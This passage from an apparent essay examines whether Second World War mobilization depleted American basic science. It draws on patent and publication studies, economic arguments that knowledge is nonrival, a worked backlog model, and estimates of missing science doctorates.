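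Gross and Sampat found that other programs also left behind new drugs, research tools, manufacturing methods, skills, partnerships and basic knowledge. CMR's attempt to make penicillin by chemical synthesis produced no usable supply during the war, but chemists drew on what they had learned when they developed new penicillins in the 1950s. Wartime chemists who studied mustard gas and related poisons found that these compounds were good tools for investigating how cells work.

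The blood program depended on Cohn's earlier studies of proteins, so Bush could have cited it for his side too. But because it also made more basic research possible, it is hard to describe as spending capital.

### Whether science as a whole gained

This evidence shows where science grew, but comparing supported with unsupported subjects cannot show whether science as a whole gained or lost. Suppose two subjects each produced 100 papers a year before the war, and afterwards the supported one produced 120 and the unsupported one 60. The method would record a 100 percent lead for the supported subject, even though total output had fallen from 200 papers to 180. In the equation, $\delta_t$ absorbs any loss common to all subjects, so a general decline of the kind Bush and Smyth described would leave $\beta_t$ unchanged.

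The problem is worse if supported subjects grew by attracting people from unsupported ones. A physiologist who gave up a peacetime topic in 1942 and never went back would add papers to the supported subjects and remove them from the unsupported ones. Both changes would increase the measured lead, even if the physiologist published only as much as before.

Gross and Sampat do not claim to have measured the total effect. Total biomedical publication grew rapidly after 1945, but they say that CMR alone should not get the credit for this. Their checks deal with a different question, which is whether CMR caused the lead that they found:

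- Before the war, the new subjects that CMR would later support were growing little faster than other new subjects. This makes it less likely that the committee had simply picked winners.
- Subjects with more CMR money grew more than subjects with less.
- The results barely changed when they allowed for whether the National Institutes of Health, which took over the last of CMR's contracts, had funded a subject after the war.
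- They found no comparable growth after the First World War in the subjects covered by a Red Cross handbook of war medicine. The government had no program like CMR in that war, so war alone does not seem to produce the effect.

These are good checks, though the one for later funding is fairly weak because it records only whether a subject received federal grants, not how much. None of them shows what happened to the total. Gross and Sampat also found that researchers increasingly combined supported subjects with topics from almost every branch of medicine. This might suggest that the benefits spread, but those papers all still count as work on supported subjects, so they do not show that the neglected ones recovered.

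The findings about CMR also may not apply to the rest of the war effort. The committee accounted for only about a twentieth of OSRD's spending, and it supported many topics that few people had worked on before. Smyth, by contrast, was worried about nuclear physics, one of the most active fields of the 1930s. The closest match to nuclear physics in the medical data may be the subjects that already existed, where the lead had largely faded by 1970.

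### Patents in places with wartime contracts

The best evidence outside medicine concerns inventions. In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat followed patents from 1930 to 1970 in what they call clusters, each a single type of technology in one county. They measured a cluster's exposure to the war effort by the share of its 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts, then compared more exposed clusters with less exposed ones.

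Before the war, patenting had followed similar paths in the clusters that would be most exposed to OSRD work and in those that would have none. By 1970, inventors in the most exposed clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those in clusters with no OSRD work, and the gap was still growing. The most striking case is electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the center of the radar work. Patenting there increased almost thirtyfold during the war, fell nearly to its prewar level afterwards, and had reached ten times the prewar level by 1960.

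The drop in the middle suggests that inventors were not simply continuing their war projects. Gross and Sampat found that neither direct follow-ups to OSRD inventions nor patents by firms and inventors that had worked for OSRD explained the later growth. They think the war research attracted other firms and inventors to the same places, where they benefited from being near one another. Postwar federal money helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

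Patents, however, measure invention rather than basic knowledge, since no one can patent a law of nature. Someone who believed that the war depleted science could even argue that a rise in patents meant Americans were using up their scientific capital faster. The comparison also has the same limit as the medical one, since a firm that moved to Middlesex County may have left somewhere else.

Gross and Sampat compared American with foreign patenting to look beyond individual counties. In the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD involvement, American patenting had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting by 1970. They conclude that the war turned American invention toward electronics and communications. This is evidence of a lasting national change in direction, but whether such a change is good for science is disputed.

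### Forman's claim that military money redirected physics

The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money had changed the kind of research American physicists did as well as the amount. On his account, it drew them away from trying to understand nature and toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, though they still believed they were choosing their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser.

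Forman's figures put the military share of funding for academic physics research at 96 percent in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to *Physics in the 20th Century*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Kaiser, 2020). Writing at the time, Phelps and Pollard (1956) said in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a large part of American physics research had been related in some way to national security for fifteen years.

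If Forman is right, the growth in postwar physics is real but matters less than it seems to. In Galison's account, Rossi's timing circuits seem to have helped basic research. Someone persuaded by Forman could equally see the many new instruments as a sign that physicists had become more interested in techniques than in nature.

One reply is that basic physics did very well under military patronage. In *Cold war and hot physics*, the historian Kevles describes physics as flourishing in these years, including high-energy particle physics as well as fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Particle physics is a difficult case for Forman because the armed forces had little practical use for most of its findings.

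Another reply is that a patron does not control what researchers discover. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) reviewed newer historical work and concluded that the source and scale of funding did not determine the results, which sometimes went against the patron's interests. They mention that researchers developed game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study war, and that it then became vital to peace studies and evolutionary biology. They also mention a military-funded project in which researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

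These replies are persuasive against the idea that military money corrupted physics, but weaker against the milder claim that it changed which questions physicists asked. A patron that supplied nearly all the money probably had some influence on that choice. According to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois, historians still argue about what Forman called the "distorting" effects of military funding. The issue is hard to settle partly because the word implies that the money pulled physics off a natural course, and nobody knows what that course would have been. Kemble's 1944 memorandum suggests that at least some physicists also had scientific reasons for wanting to move into nuclear and solid-state physics.

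Forman's argument also does not support Bush's warning very well. Bush feared that too little basic research would leave the country without new applications. Forman describes a period when physicists had plenty of money and produced many applications, and he objects to how this affected their choice of problems.

### Field's claim that mobilization held back productivity

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field argues against the common belief that war production made American industry more efficient. He estimates that manufacturing productivity, meaning output relative to the labor and capital used, was lower in 1948 than in 1941.

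Field blames the disruption of mobilization. Manufacturers had to switch suddenly to products they had little experience making, and then switch back a few years later. Shortages of materials held up production, and much of what workers had learned about building bombers or tanks was of little use in peacetime. He thinks most of the productive capacity behind postwar prosperity was already in place by 1941.

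This strongly challenges the claim that the war was good for the American economy in general, but Field's evidence concerns the economy, not basic science. A car factory can lose efficiency when it starts making aircraft, whatever physicists and chemists are discovering at the time. His findings are also compatible with those of Gross and Sampat, who found a lead in patents that was still growing in 1970, long after the years of disruption. Field attributes the decline to shortages of materials and abrupt changes in what factories made, not to a shortage of new scientific discoveries, so his figures would not confirm Bush's warning even if they are entirely correct.

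## The case that knowledge is not used up

Bush's phrase "scientific capital" suggests that applying a discovery uses some of it up, as spending uses up money. Economists' standard objection is that a discovery is still there after someone applies it. This objection does not depend on whether war research later helped or harmed science. If the economists are right, the metaphor is misleading, and Bush's warning needs restating before anyone can judge whether it was true.

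### Why using a result does not remove it

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described research as the production of information and pointed out that information is an unusual thing to buy and sell. A buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, and a manufacturer needs no more of it to make ten thousand units of a product than to make ten.

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) explained this point by distinguishing rival goods from nonrival ones. A good is rival if one person's use of it rules out another's, and nonrival if one person's use "in no way limits" anyone else's. A scientific law is nonrival, whereas corn is rival because a farmer who eats it cannot plant it.

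Romer's example is a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but it can reuse the design. In symbols:

$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X)$$

Here $F$ is output, $A$ is nonrival inputs such as designs and scientific laws, $X$ is all rival inputs, and $\lambda$ is the multiple by which the firm expands. Output grows in proportion to $X$ while $A$ stays the same. In a later paper, Romer gave the example of Du Pont, which could still use its secret process for making Lycra after the process was allegedly stolen.

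The science behind the war's products was not used up either. Several drug companies worked from Fleming's discovery of penicillin at the same time, and afterwards a chemist could learn as much from his 1929 paper as before.

Romer also distinguishes rivalry from excludability, which is whether an owner can keep other people from using something. By 1945, military secrecy had made a great deal of knowledge excludable. A physicist outside the radar program could not use a classified report on microwave circuits, but nobody had used the report up, and the government could make it available by declassifying it. Rabi's returning physicist found little new literature to read, perhaps because of secrecy as well as a lack of discoveries.

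Arrow also argued that private firms will probably do too little research, because they cannot capture most of what their findings are worth to others. This is a reason for public funding whether or not the war depleted basic science.

### The objection to the linear model

Historians of technology object to a different assumption, that new technology begins with basic research. The National Science Foundation stated this assumption in its second annual report, which Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes. The Foundation generalized Bush's warning, saying that applied work without matching basic research would limit progress to "minor improvements and refinements of obsolete processes and equipment."

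Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, argue that the rule gets the usual order of events wrong. An engineer who wants a better carburetor starts with what they already know, then asks colleagues, searches the literature, and consults experts in the field. They need new research only if all of these fail. Kline and Rosenberg therefore divide science into the store of existing knowledge and the research that adds to it, and they think innovators rely mostly on the store. Any one year's research adds only a small fraction to that store. If this is right, five years of reduced basic research should make little difference to most engineers, which agrees with what Project Hindsight's teams found about weapons.

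Their history of electric power also suggests that the Foundation's "minor improvements" can add up. Power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910, and less than nine tenths of a pound by the 1960s. Engineers achieved this nearly eightfold gain through many small changes to alloys, boilers and turbines, without any sudden major change in the process. Some of these changes no doubt drew on new science, but a country can evidently make large gains by refining the technology it already has.

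Synthetic rubber is a better case for the war years. Chemists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that few people had reason to make synthetic rubber. The Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber and raised its price. Wartime production then lowered the cost of synthetic rubber enough for it to keep a market in peacetime. The chemistry had gone unused for more than twenty years because natural rubber was cheap, so the delay is not evidence of whether scientists were making enough discoveries.

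Technology can also come before science. Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyze the parallel circuit for his electric lighting system, and Ludwig Prandtl's work on the flow of air over wings led to a new branch of mathematics. Edgerton (2008) adds that industrial firms, not universities, pioneered the scientific study of photography, metals and semiconductors.

In 1991 Rosenberg wrote, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). The model may be too easy a target. Edgerton, in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, complains that no academic would defend it, yet historians keep building their accounts around it, so scholars end up "arguing against clichés." Bush himself may not have held it, and Backhouse and Maas note that historians have examined whether his report affirmed it. At one point Bush called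 basic research the "pacemaker of technological progress," a claim about speed that is easier to defend than the idea of a fund that people can overdraw.

The criticism also does not cover the hardest cases. Kline and Rosenberg exclude military innovation from their chapter, and they accept that research led to some revolutionary technologies, including semiconductors and lasers. The atomic bomb is another example. Someone can therefore reject the claim that all technology begins with basic research and still worry about the technologies that do.

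### How a backlog could still run out

There is a good reply to the economists. Anyone can go on using a result forever, but people can put it to use for the first time only once. The easy applications of what scientists already know may therefore run short even though the results themselves remain. The reply concerns the backlog, not the total of known results, and simple bookkeeping is enough to state it:

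$$B_{t+1} = B_t + N_t - U_t$$

$B_t$ is the backlog at the start of year $t$. During that year, researchers add $N_t$ new usable results, and engineers, doctors and others use $U_t$ results for the first time.

Suppose a country enters a war with a backlog of 30 unused scientific results. Each year engineers apply 6 results for the first time, and scientists, most of whom are busy with weapons, add 1. The backlog shrinks by 5 a year, so 5 results remain after five years of war. After a sixth year none would remain, and engineers could then apply only 1 new result a year. In general, the backlog lasts $B_0/(U-N)$ years, where $B_0$ is the initial backlog, $U$ is the number of results first applied each year, and $N$ is the number added each year.

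The outcome depends heavily on the starting backlog and the length of the war. In each row below, engineers want to use 6 results a year and scientists add 1.

| Backlog at the start | Years of diversion | Backlog at the end | First uses missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 (empty after year 4) | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 (empty after year 6) | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

A country with a backlog of 30 would notice nothing wrong during a five-year war, since engineers would still find six applications every year. This is awkward for the argument, because wartime success would look the same whether the backlog was nearly gone or barely touched.

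Whether a shortage follows depends on how fast research recovers. If scientists return to 6 new results a year immediately, the backlog stays at 5 and there is never a shortage. If they instead add 2 in the first year of peace, 3 in the second, and so on up to 6 in the fifth, the backlog runs out in the second year, and engineers miss five first uses before research catches up. So Bush could have been right to worry even if the backlog had lasted through the war.

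The numbers in these examples are invented. Nobody has measured how many usable results remained unused in 1945, or how fast people were applying them and scientists were adding new ones. The backlog probably also differed widely between fields. Smyth's remarks about weapons suggest it was small in nuclear physics, and the history of DDT suggests it was larger in chemistry.

The bookkeeping also leaves out things that would make a shortage milder. It counts only first uses, although engineers can find many uses for a result such as Maxwell's theory. It treats the usable results as a fixed list, although a change in price made synthetic rubber worth producing and a new instrument can make an old finding useful. Applied work can also add to $N$, as Edwin Cohn's blood program did. Engineers would use the easiest results first, so later applications would gradually take longer and cost more,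 and the rate would not drop from six a year to one overnight.

Adding up the equation over several years shows more exactly where the harm would lie:

$$\sum U_t = B_{\text{start}} + \sum N_t - B_{\text{end}}$$

Over a long enough period, the number of first uses depends on the starting backlog and on how many results scientists add. Using results quickly does not reduce that number. If the war brought penicillin into use several years early, patients benefited sooner, and later engineers lost only the chance to develop it themselves. The loss comes from research that scientists did not do. If they would have added 6 results a year in peacetime but added 1 a year during the war, the country is 25 results short after five years, however many it applied. Bush's remark about living on fat therefore puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because existing results were there to be used and the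 problem was that few scientists were adding new ones.

### Lost access to research in the First World War

The best measurement of how an interruption can harm science comes from the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when scientists on each side lost touch with the other side's research. From 1914 foreign journals arrived late, and organizers canceled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its allies. Among references to recent work, the share going to enemy research fell by about 85 percent relative to the share going to research from home. References to enemy papers from before the war did not drop as much, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it out of spite.

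To find out whether this hurt the scientists' own research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using their publications in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They defined frontier knowledge as the most cited papers in each subject, counting citations up to the present, and tried cutoffs of the top 1, 3 and 5 percent. For each field in each country, they calculated what share of the frontier work that scientists cited before the war came from home, from friendly countries and from future enemies.

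American biochemists, for instance, had taken 32 percent of their frontier citations from the enemy side, mainly Germany, and American biologists only 6 percent. If access to recent work matters, biochemists' output should have fallen more after 1914. With the frontier defined as the top 1 percent, the estimates imply that biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. For Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, the estimated fall was 55 percent relative to a field that had relied entirely on domestic research.

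The effect was about twice as large for the top 1 percent of papers as for the top 3 percent, so most of the harm came from losing access to the very best work. Scientists cut off from it also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about its entire prewar level, but such papers were so rare that the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

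General wartime disruption does not seem to explain these results. They held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work, and when they accounted for deaths and for fighting on a country's own soil. A comparison among American fields alone showed a similar decline, but this evidence is weaker because it covers only eleven fields. Like Gross and Sampat's study of medicine, however, this study cannot show how much science lost in total.

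The one-third figure should not be applied to the United States in 1941 to 1945. In the First World War, researchers on the other side went on producing results that American biochemists could not easily read, and the boycott extended this break into peacetime. In the Second, leading American scientists largely stopped doing basic research, and many of the results they might have missed had not been produced anywhere. The United States had also taken in some of Europe's best scientists by then. Within the United States, the closest parallel to the earlier break in access is probably OSRD's secrecy.

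Still, the findings weaken one reassurance that Kline and Rosenberg seem to offer. Engineers may be able to work for years from old, well-established knowledge, but scientists at the forefront of a field depend heavily on a few recent papers. A gap in basic research could therefore slow further basic research well before it affected industry.

### Time and training

Even if knowledge cannot be used up, the war left scientists less time for other research, as when physicists worked on radar. Scientists' time is rival, meaning that one use of it rules out another, although their discoveries are not. Romer contrasts a design, which any number of people can use at once, with the ability to add, which belongs to a person who cannot be in two places or solve many problems at the same time.

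A rough estimate of the delay to physics assumes that physicists add to basic knowledge in proportion to how many are working on it. If OSRD's 78 percent of top physicists is typical and they were away for four years, the delay would be about three years. This assumes that the absent physicists learned nothing useful for basic research, which is too pessimistic, as Rossi's timing circuits show. It also assumes that they all came back and that young people kept entering the field as usual.

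Romer points out that a scientific law outlives the person who found it, but skills die with their owner, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. The war would delay research for longer if young people did not train as scientists while it lasted.

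## How far publication fell and how fast it recovered

The estimate of a three-year delay in physics came from counting the physicists who left. Counts of published papers are a more direct guide to how many new results appeared each year. They can help show whether open basic research nearly stopped during the war and whether it later returned to its prewar trend.

### The fall in physics

Reporters noticed the fall as early as 1942, when Time wrote that technical journals were thinner by as much as 50 percent and that nearly three out of four American physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year before. Physicists presented only 50 papers at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, instead of the usual 150 or more. Edward Condon, a physicist at Westinghouse, said the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medical research.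 Time expected the journals to get thinner still, because much of the work they were printing had been finished a year earlier. It also wrote that basic research in most sciences "no longer exists," rather than continuing in secret.

The prediction about the journals was right, at least for physics. Perc (2013), in *Self-organization of progress across the century of physics*, analyzed more than half a million papers published in the American Physical Society's journals between 1893 and 2012. Output fell from nearly 100 papers a month before the war to below 10 during it, and returned to near 100 afterwards.

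Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, used the same society's journals but found a smaller, fivefold fall. This is probably mostly because Perc gives monthly figures, which show the worst months separately, while Milojević averaged over two years at a time, which mixes them with better ones. She also removed comments, replies, corrections and publishers' notes. This would also make the fall look smaller if physicists stopped writing comments sooner than articles. The fivefold figure is the better guide to how much physics went unpublished over the whole war.

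Milojević also examined whether the remaining papers covered a narrower range of topics. She broke the titles into phrases of up to three words, ignoring general words such as "study" and "method," and counted how many different phrases appeared in a fixed amount of title text. Titles about cosmic rays, crystals and sound will contain more different phrases than titles about cosmic rays alone. She fixed the amount of text because a longer list of titles will nearly always contain more different phrases. Her standard amount was 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles. For the decades when physicists published less, she used 3,000 phrases and scaled up the result.

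By this measure, the range of topics in physics did not shrink during the war. The measure uses a fixed amount of text, so this means a batch of wartime papers was as varied as a prewar batch of the same size. With a fifth as many papers, physicists presumably still covered fewer topics in total. The measure could also have missed a narrowing that lasted only a year or two. It takes roughly 900 articles to supply 3,000 phrases, and at 20 articles a month the journals would have needed almost four years to print that many. Still, physicists seem to have cut back across the whole subject rather than abandoning some branches and keeping up others.

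### Other fields and countries

Publication fell much less in science as a whole than in physics. *A Century of Science* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2017) examined 89 million papers from 1900 to 2015 and found that the yearly number doubled about every 12 years, with interruptions around 1915 and 1940. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four large databases and looked for dates when growth sped up or slowed down. Including a separate wartime period hardly improved its description of science as a whole. When it divided the sciences into two groups, it found a decline between 1936 and 1943 in the physical and technical sciences but no matching decline in the life sciences.

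That decline appears to have begun three years before the war in Europe. The estimated dates may be wrong, but the Nazi government had been driving scientists out of Germany since 1933, and that may also have contributed. Cardona and Marx's *The disaster of the Nazi-power in science* found that the two leading German physics journals went from publishing hundreds of papers a year to almost none in 1945. Publication in the American *Physical Review* fell less sharply. The contrast supports Bush's claim that Europe could not fill the gap, although many of the physicists who had left Germany were by then working in the United States or Britain.

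Milojević found no wartime fall in astronomy papers. However, Knödlseder (2026) found in *Demographics and Growth of the Astronomy and Astrophysics Community* that the number of people publishing in the field dropped markedly in 1939 and recovered after the war. Milojević relied on one British and two American journals for those years, while Knödlseder used an international database of about 717,000 publications. Astronomers outside Britain and the United States may therefore account for most of the fall.

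Knödlseder also estimated how many astronomers paused publishing. He counted astronomers as active in every year between their first and last papers, provided no gap between papers exceeded ten years. In an average year, 41 percent of active astronomers published nothing, compared with 58 percent at the wartime peak. The share who published therefore fell from 59 to 42 percent, a drop of less than a third. The 58 percent excludes astronomers who had already stopped for good, because they no longer counted as active. But Knödlseder found only a limited rise in the share of astronomers publishing their last paper during the war, so most of those who stopped must have come back.

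Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, counted papers in one mathematical specialty, determinants and matrices, and found a gap between 1940 and 1945 equal to about three years of normal work. Output had been fairly steady since about 1880, so losing three years' papers out of six means it fell by about half.

Time's statement that basic research had ceased in most sciences was therefore too strong, although physics publication nearly stopped in the worst months.

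### What a gap does to a field's literature

The lasting damage from such a gap depends less on how deep it is than on where output starts again. Suppose that a field has a stock of 2,000 papers when a war begins. It would normally publish 100 papers in the first year, and its output would grow by 5 percent a year. (The rate is realistic, since Milojević found that physics papers doubled every 16 years, which is about 4.4 percent a year.) Without a war, the stock after $n$ years would be:

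$$S_n = 2{,}000 \times 1.05^n$$

Now suppose that output falls to a fifth of this trend for five years. Scientists would have published 553 papers in that time but publish only 111, so 442 are missing. The stock should have reached 2,553, and the shortfall is:

$$\frac{442}{2{,}553} \approx 17\%$$

The table compares three ways in which output might then develop.

| Output after the five years | Yearly output twenty years later | Stock at the end of the gap | Stock twenty years later |
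|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to trend at once | On trend | 17% short | 6.5% short |
| Restarts at 100 papers a year and grows 5% a year | 22% below trend | 17% short | 20% short |
| Grows 5% a year from its wartime level | 80% below trend | 17% short | 56% short |

If output returns to trend, scientists never publish the 442 missing papers, but the shortfall shrinks relative to the growing literature. Twenty years later, it equals 6.5 percent of the 6,773 papers that should exist by then. The field is nearly four years behind when the war ends and less than a year and a half behind twenty years later.

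If output instead restarts at 100 papers a year, the field never regains the five years of growth it lost. The trend would by then have reached 128 papers a year, so annual output stays about 22 percent below it. The shortfall in the stock of papers grows toward 22 percent over time.

Growth from the wartime level is an extreme case, because it would mean that the scientists who had left never returned and nobody replaced them.

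### Which path science followed

Perc's figures do not show whether physics was returning to its prewar trend. Output was nearly 100 papers a month both before and after the war, so physics may have restarted where it left off, or it may have been passing through its old level on the way back to trend. Perc displayed the counts as colors on a logarithmic scale, which makes it hard to tell 100 papers from 128.

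Later citations are more informative. In 1965 Price plotted the share of citations in the 1961 *Science Citation Index* that went to works from each year back to 1862. The share dipped for works published during each world war. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, reexamined the plot and compared it with two patterns of lasting loss he thought one might expect. In one, science would resume growing from its wartime low. In the other, it would recover only part of the loss before growing at its usual rate. The data fitted neither, because within some years of each war citations were back exactly where they would have been without the war.

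Griffith could not explain this. He found it especially strange after the First World War, when France, Britain and Germany had lost a significant part of a generation of scientists. He also could not see why two such different wars produced dips of almost the same depth and length.

Price's evidence is weaker for the Second World War than for the First. He fitted the curve by eye. Scientists also cite recent work more than old work, and the papers of the late 1940s were still fairly recent in 1961. This would have raised their share of citations and made the recovery look more complete than it was.

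Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, largely avoided this problem by analyzing about 755 million references from papers published between 1980 and 2012, when work from the late 1940s was no longer recent. They concluded that the Second World War was only a temporary low point in the growth of science. They also quote an earlier study by Anthony van Raan, who described an "astonishing 'recovery'" after both wars, to roughly the level one would have predicted from the prewar years.

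Price's 1951 study concluded that the wars had prevented more papers than they had stimulated. This can be true even if yearly output fully recovered, as Griffith found, because Price counted all the papers published to date. He was writing only about five years after the war, and in the worked example, a field whose yearly output had fully returned to trend would still have a cumulative total about 14 percent below trend at that point.

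Bornmann and colleagues (2020), who also used running totals, found that the world's stock of publications grew by 3.78 percent a year from 1881 to 1952 and by 5.08 percent a year afterwards. At those rates, a stock that was 17 percent short in 1952 would catch up with its old path in about fifteen years. The old path is a fairly low standard, though, because the earlier period included both world wars and the Depression. In Britain the stock grew by 2.62 percent a year from 1940 to 1948 and by 6.80 percent a year from 1948 to 1959. Even the wartime rate was far above the 1 percent or so in the worked example, so British science as a whole must have lost much less than American physics did.

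The start of the faster growth is less clear. In their main analysis, Bornmann and Mutz dated it to about 1926, which would mean science was already growing faster before the war. When they used only references from papers published in 2012, the date moved to 1942. Their method also exaggerates growth, because older papers receive fewer citations than newer ones.

Growth rates measured from 1945 may partly reflect recovery from the war. Knödlseder found that the number of people publishing in physics grew by 6.1 percent a year between 1900 and 1950 and by 11.3 percent a year between 1945 and 1975. A field that starts at a fifth of its trend needs about 5.5 percent of extra growth a year for thirty years to return to that trend. If the number of physicists publishing had fallen as far as the number of papers, this rebound would account for all of the apparent acceleration. In astronomy, by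 contrast, the number of authors hardly grew in the first half of the century, and rapid growth began only around 1955, which Knödlseder connects with the space race.

The data best fit a return to the prewar trend. The evidence is stronger for science as a whole than for American physics, where output fell the most and the published figures for the first years of peace are rough. But none of these counts suggests that yearly output stayed permanently below the trend.

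### What the counts miss

Secrecy makes the fall look deeper than it was, because physicists could not publish their wartime work on fission. Some of that work appeared after 1945, which also makes the recovery look faster, though probably not by much. Even if all 270 Los Alamos reports that the military had declassified by 1947 had become articles, they would have filled the physics journals for less than three months at the prewar rate. Other laboratories had reports to release too, but the missing papers amounted to several years of normal output. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that research may have continued in secret even more vigorously than before. That may be true of research in general, but most wartime research was applied.

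Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of discoveries. Price gave every paper equal weight, and he noted that this is safe only if the mix of important and minor papers stays about the same. Military projects had taken most of the leading physicists by the end of 1941, so a smaller share of the papers that still appeared was probably important. If so, a fivefold fall in papers understates the loss of discoveries. Citation counts partly address this problem because they give more weight to work that other scientists used, and they too recovered after the war.

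Milojević's work gives another reason not to measure knowledge by the number of papers. Over the period she studied, the number of papers grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, while the range of topics grew only a few times over. In the 1970s the number of physics papers stopped rising, yet the range of topics widened faster than at any other time. After the war, the number of papers recovered first, and the range of topics in physics did not begin to grow very rapidly until the late 1950s.

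This delay fits J. Robert Oppenheimer's account at the time. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote that the war had left a "great gap" in physical science, and that professional work in physics had perhaps stopped more completely in the United States than anywhere else. Yet barely two years after the fighting ended, he said, physics was booming. He thought that wartime inventions such as reactors and microwave equipment, and governments' eagerness to pay for research, were important to the boom but "only a small part of the story." Much of the new knowledge, he wrote, had grown directly out of what physicists had been doing almost a decade earlier.

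Oppenheimer had no counts to support this, and he may have been inclined to give pure science the credit. But he had run Los Alamos, so he had little reason to play down what wartime research had contributed. If he was right, many of the questions that physicists left in 1940 were still worth pursuing when they came back, and the gap had delayed the answers without making them much harder to find. This is more optimistic than his remarks of 1945, when he described the war years as exploitation of what was already known. The two views are compatible, because physicists could have spent five years applying old results and then returned to unfinished work.

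Federal money may still have produced the recovery, in which case the return to trend would show only that the government had repaired the damage. But citations recovered just as fully after the First World War, when no government was supporting basic research on anything like the scale of the late 1940s. Scientists returning to their laboratories after a war may therefore be able to restore the old rate of publication without a large increase in public money. Griffith recalled that Price privately doubted whether funding could do much to change science. The faster growth after 1952, however, is harder to explain without a large increase in public money.

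## The shortage of trained scientists

Publication can recover once established scientists return to their laboratories, but a field also needs young people to succeed them. This was the part of Bush's warning that he put numbers on. He was worried about a training deficit, the number of scientists who would have earned degrees if not for the war, and he expected it to keep growing for years after the fighting stopped.

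### How the graduate schools emptied

Congress introduced the draft in the autumn of 1940. By June 1945, when Henry Allen Moe's committee on scientific talent reported to Bush, the armed forces had taken nearly every physically fit graduate student in science except some 2,400 men whom officials had reserved for civilian war research. Science undergraduates had gone too, and young men ready to start a science degree could not start one. Apart from medical and engineering students in Army and Navy programs, almost the only men over 18 still taking a full course in science were those who had failed the military's physical examination.

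*The Danger Lies in the Future* (Stone, 2026), a history of student deferment, reports that President Roosevelt had opposed deferring students because he feared that men would use college to avoid service. Officials did try early in the war to keep people in critical fields out of the military. M. H. Trytten, who directed the Office of Scientific Personnel at the National Research Council, recalled that the attempt failed partly because nobody could clearly distinguish a professional scientist from a graduate with some scientific training.

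The Army made poor use of many of the scientists it drafted. In Delo's survey, 48 percent of draftees said that the services had used their technical skills badly or not at all, compared with 23 percent of those commissioned directly. Of the 2,176 people who suggested how to allocate scientists in a future war, only one in a thousand wanted to keep the existing draft system.

According to Bush, the United States had almost completely suspended scientific education, and neither its allies nor, as far as he knew, its enemies had "done anything so radical." He attributed the suspension to a principle he otherwise admired, that a democracy at war should give nobody special treatment. This principle conflicted with a second, that each man should serve where he was most useful. Bush believed the country had generally balanced the two well but had sent too many young scientists to do nonscientific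 work.

The Moe committee wrote that the allies and enemies had maintained or even expanded their training of scientists, but it gave no enrollment figures. The claim is doubtful for Germany, whose government had driven out many of its best science teachers before the war. It may also be overstated for the allies. The historian David Kaiser found that new physics doctorates also increased very rapidly in Britain and Canada just after the war. Expanding universities could explain this, but so could many students finishing degrees that the war had delayed.

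### The estimates of Bush and Steelman

Bush reported that the country had already lost about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology because of the war, and that the loss of advanced degrees would reach about 17,000 by 1955. Two years later John Steelman, a close adviser to President Truman, gave much lower figures in *Science and Public Policy*. In a passage that Stone quotes, he estimated that the country had 90,000 fewer bachelors and 5,000 fewer doctors of science than if prewar trends had continued.

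Bush may seem to have exaggerated the loss of doctorates more than threefold, but most of the difference comes from the dates. His figure originated with the American Institute of Physics, which prepared it for the Moe committee. The calculation started from prewar numbers of graduate students and doctorates and allowed for the years it takes to train a scientist. It gave these results:

| Field | Missing doctorates, 1941–44 | Missing in 1945 (estimate) | Missing in 1946–55 (forecast) | Total |
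|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 665 | 725 | 4,910 | 6,300 |
| Chemistry | 240 | 550 | 4,460 | 5,250 |
| Physics | 251 | 160 | 1,589 | 2,000 |
| Mathematics | 161 | 100 | 939 | 1,200 |
| Engineering | 148 | 82 | 730 | 960 |
| Psychology | 96 | 84 | 550 | 730 |
| Geology | 63 | 50 | 317 | 430 |
| All fields | 1,624 | 1,751 | 13,495 | 16,870 |

Only a fifth of the missing doctorates, 3,375, belonged to the years up to 1945. The rest were a forecast. Spread evenly over ten years, the forecast comes to about 1,350 a year, which would bring the total to about 4,700 at the end of 1946 and 6,100 at the end of 1947. Steelman published his figure of 5,000 in August 1947, so he and Bush roughly agreed about the loss up to that point. (If the institute expected the heaviest losses in the first years of peace, its figure for 1947 would be somewhat higher.)

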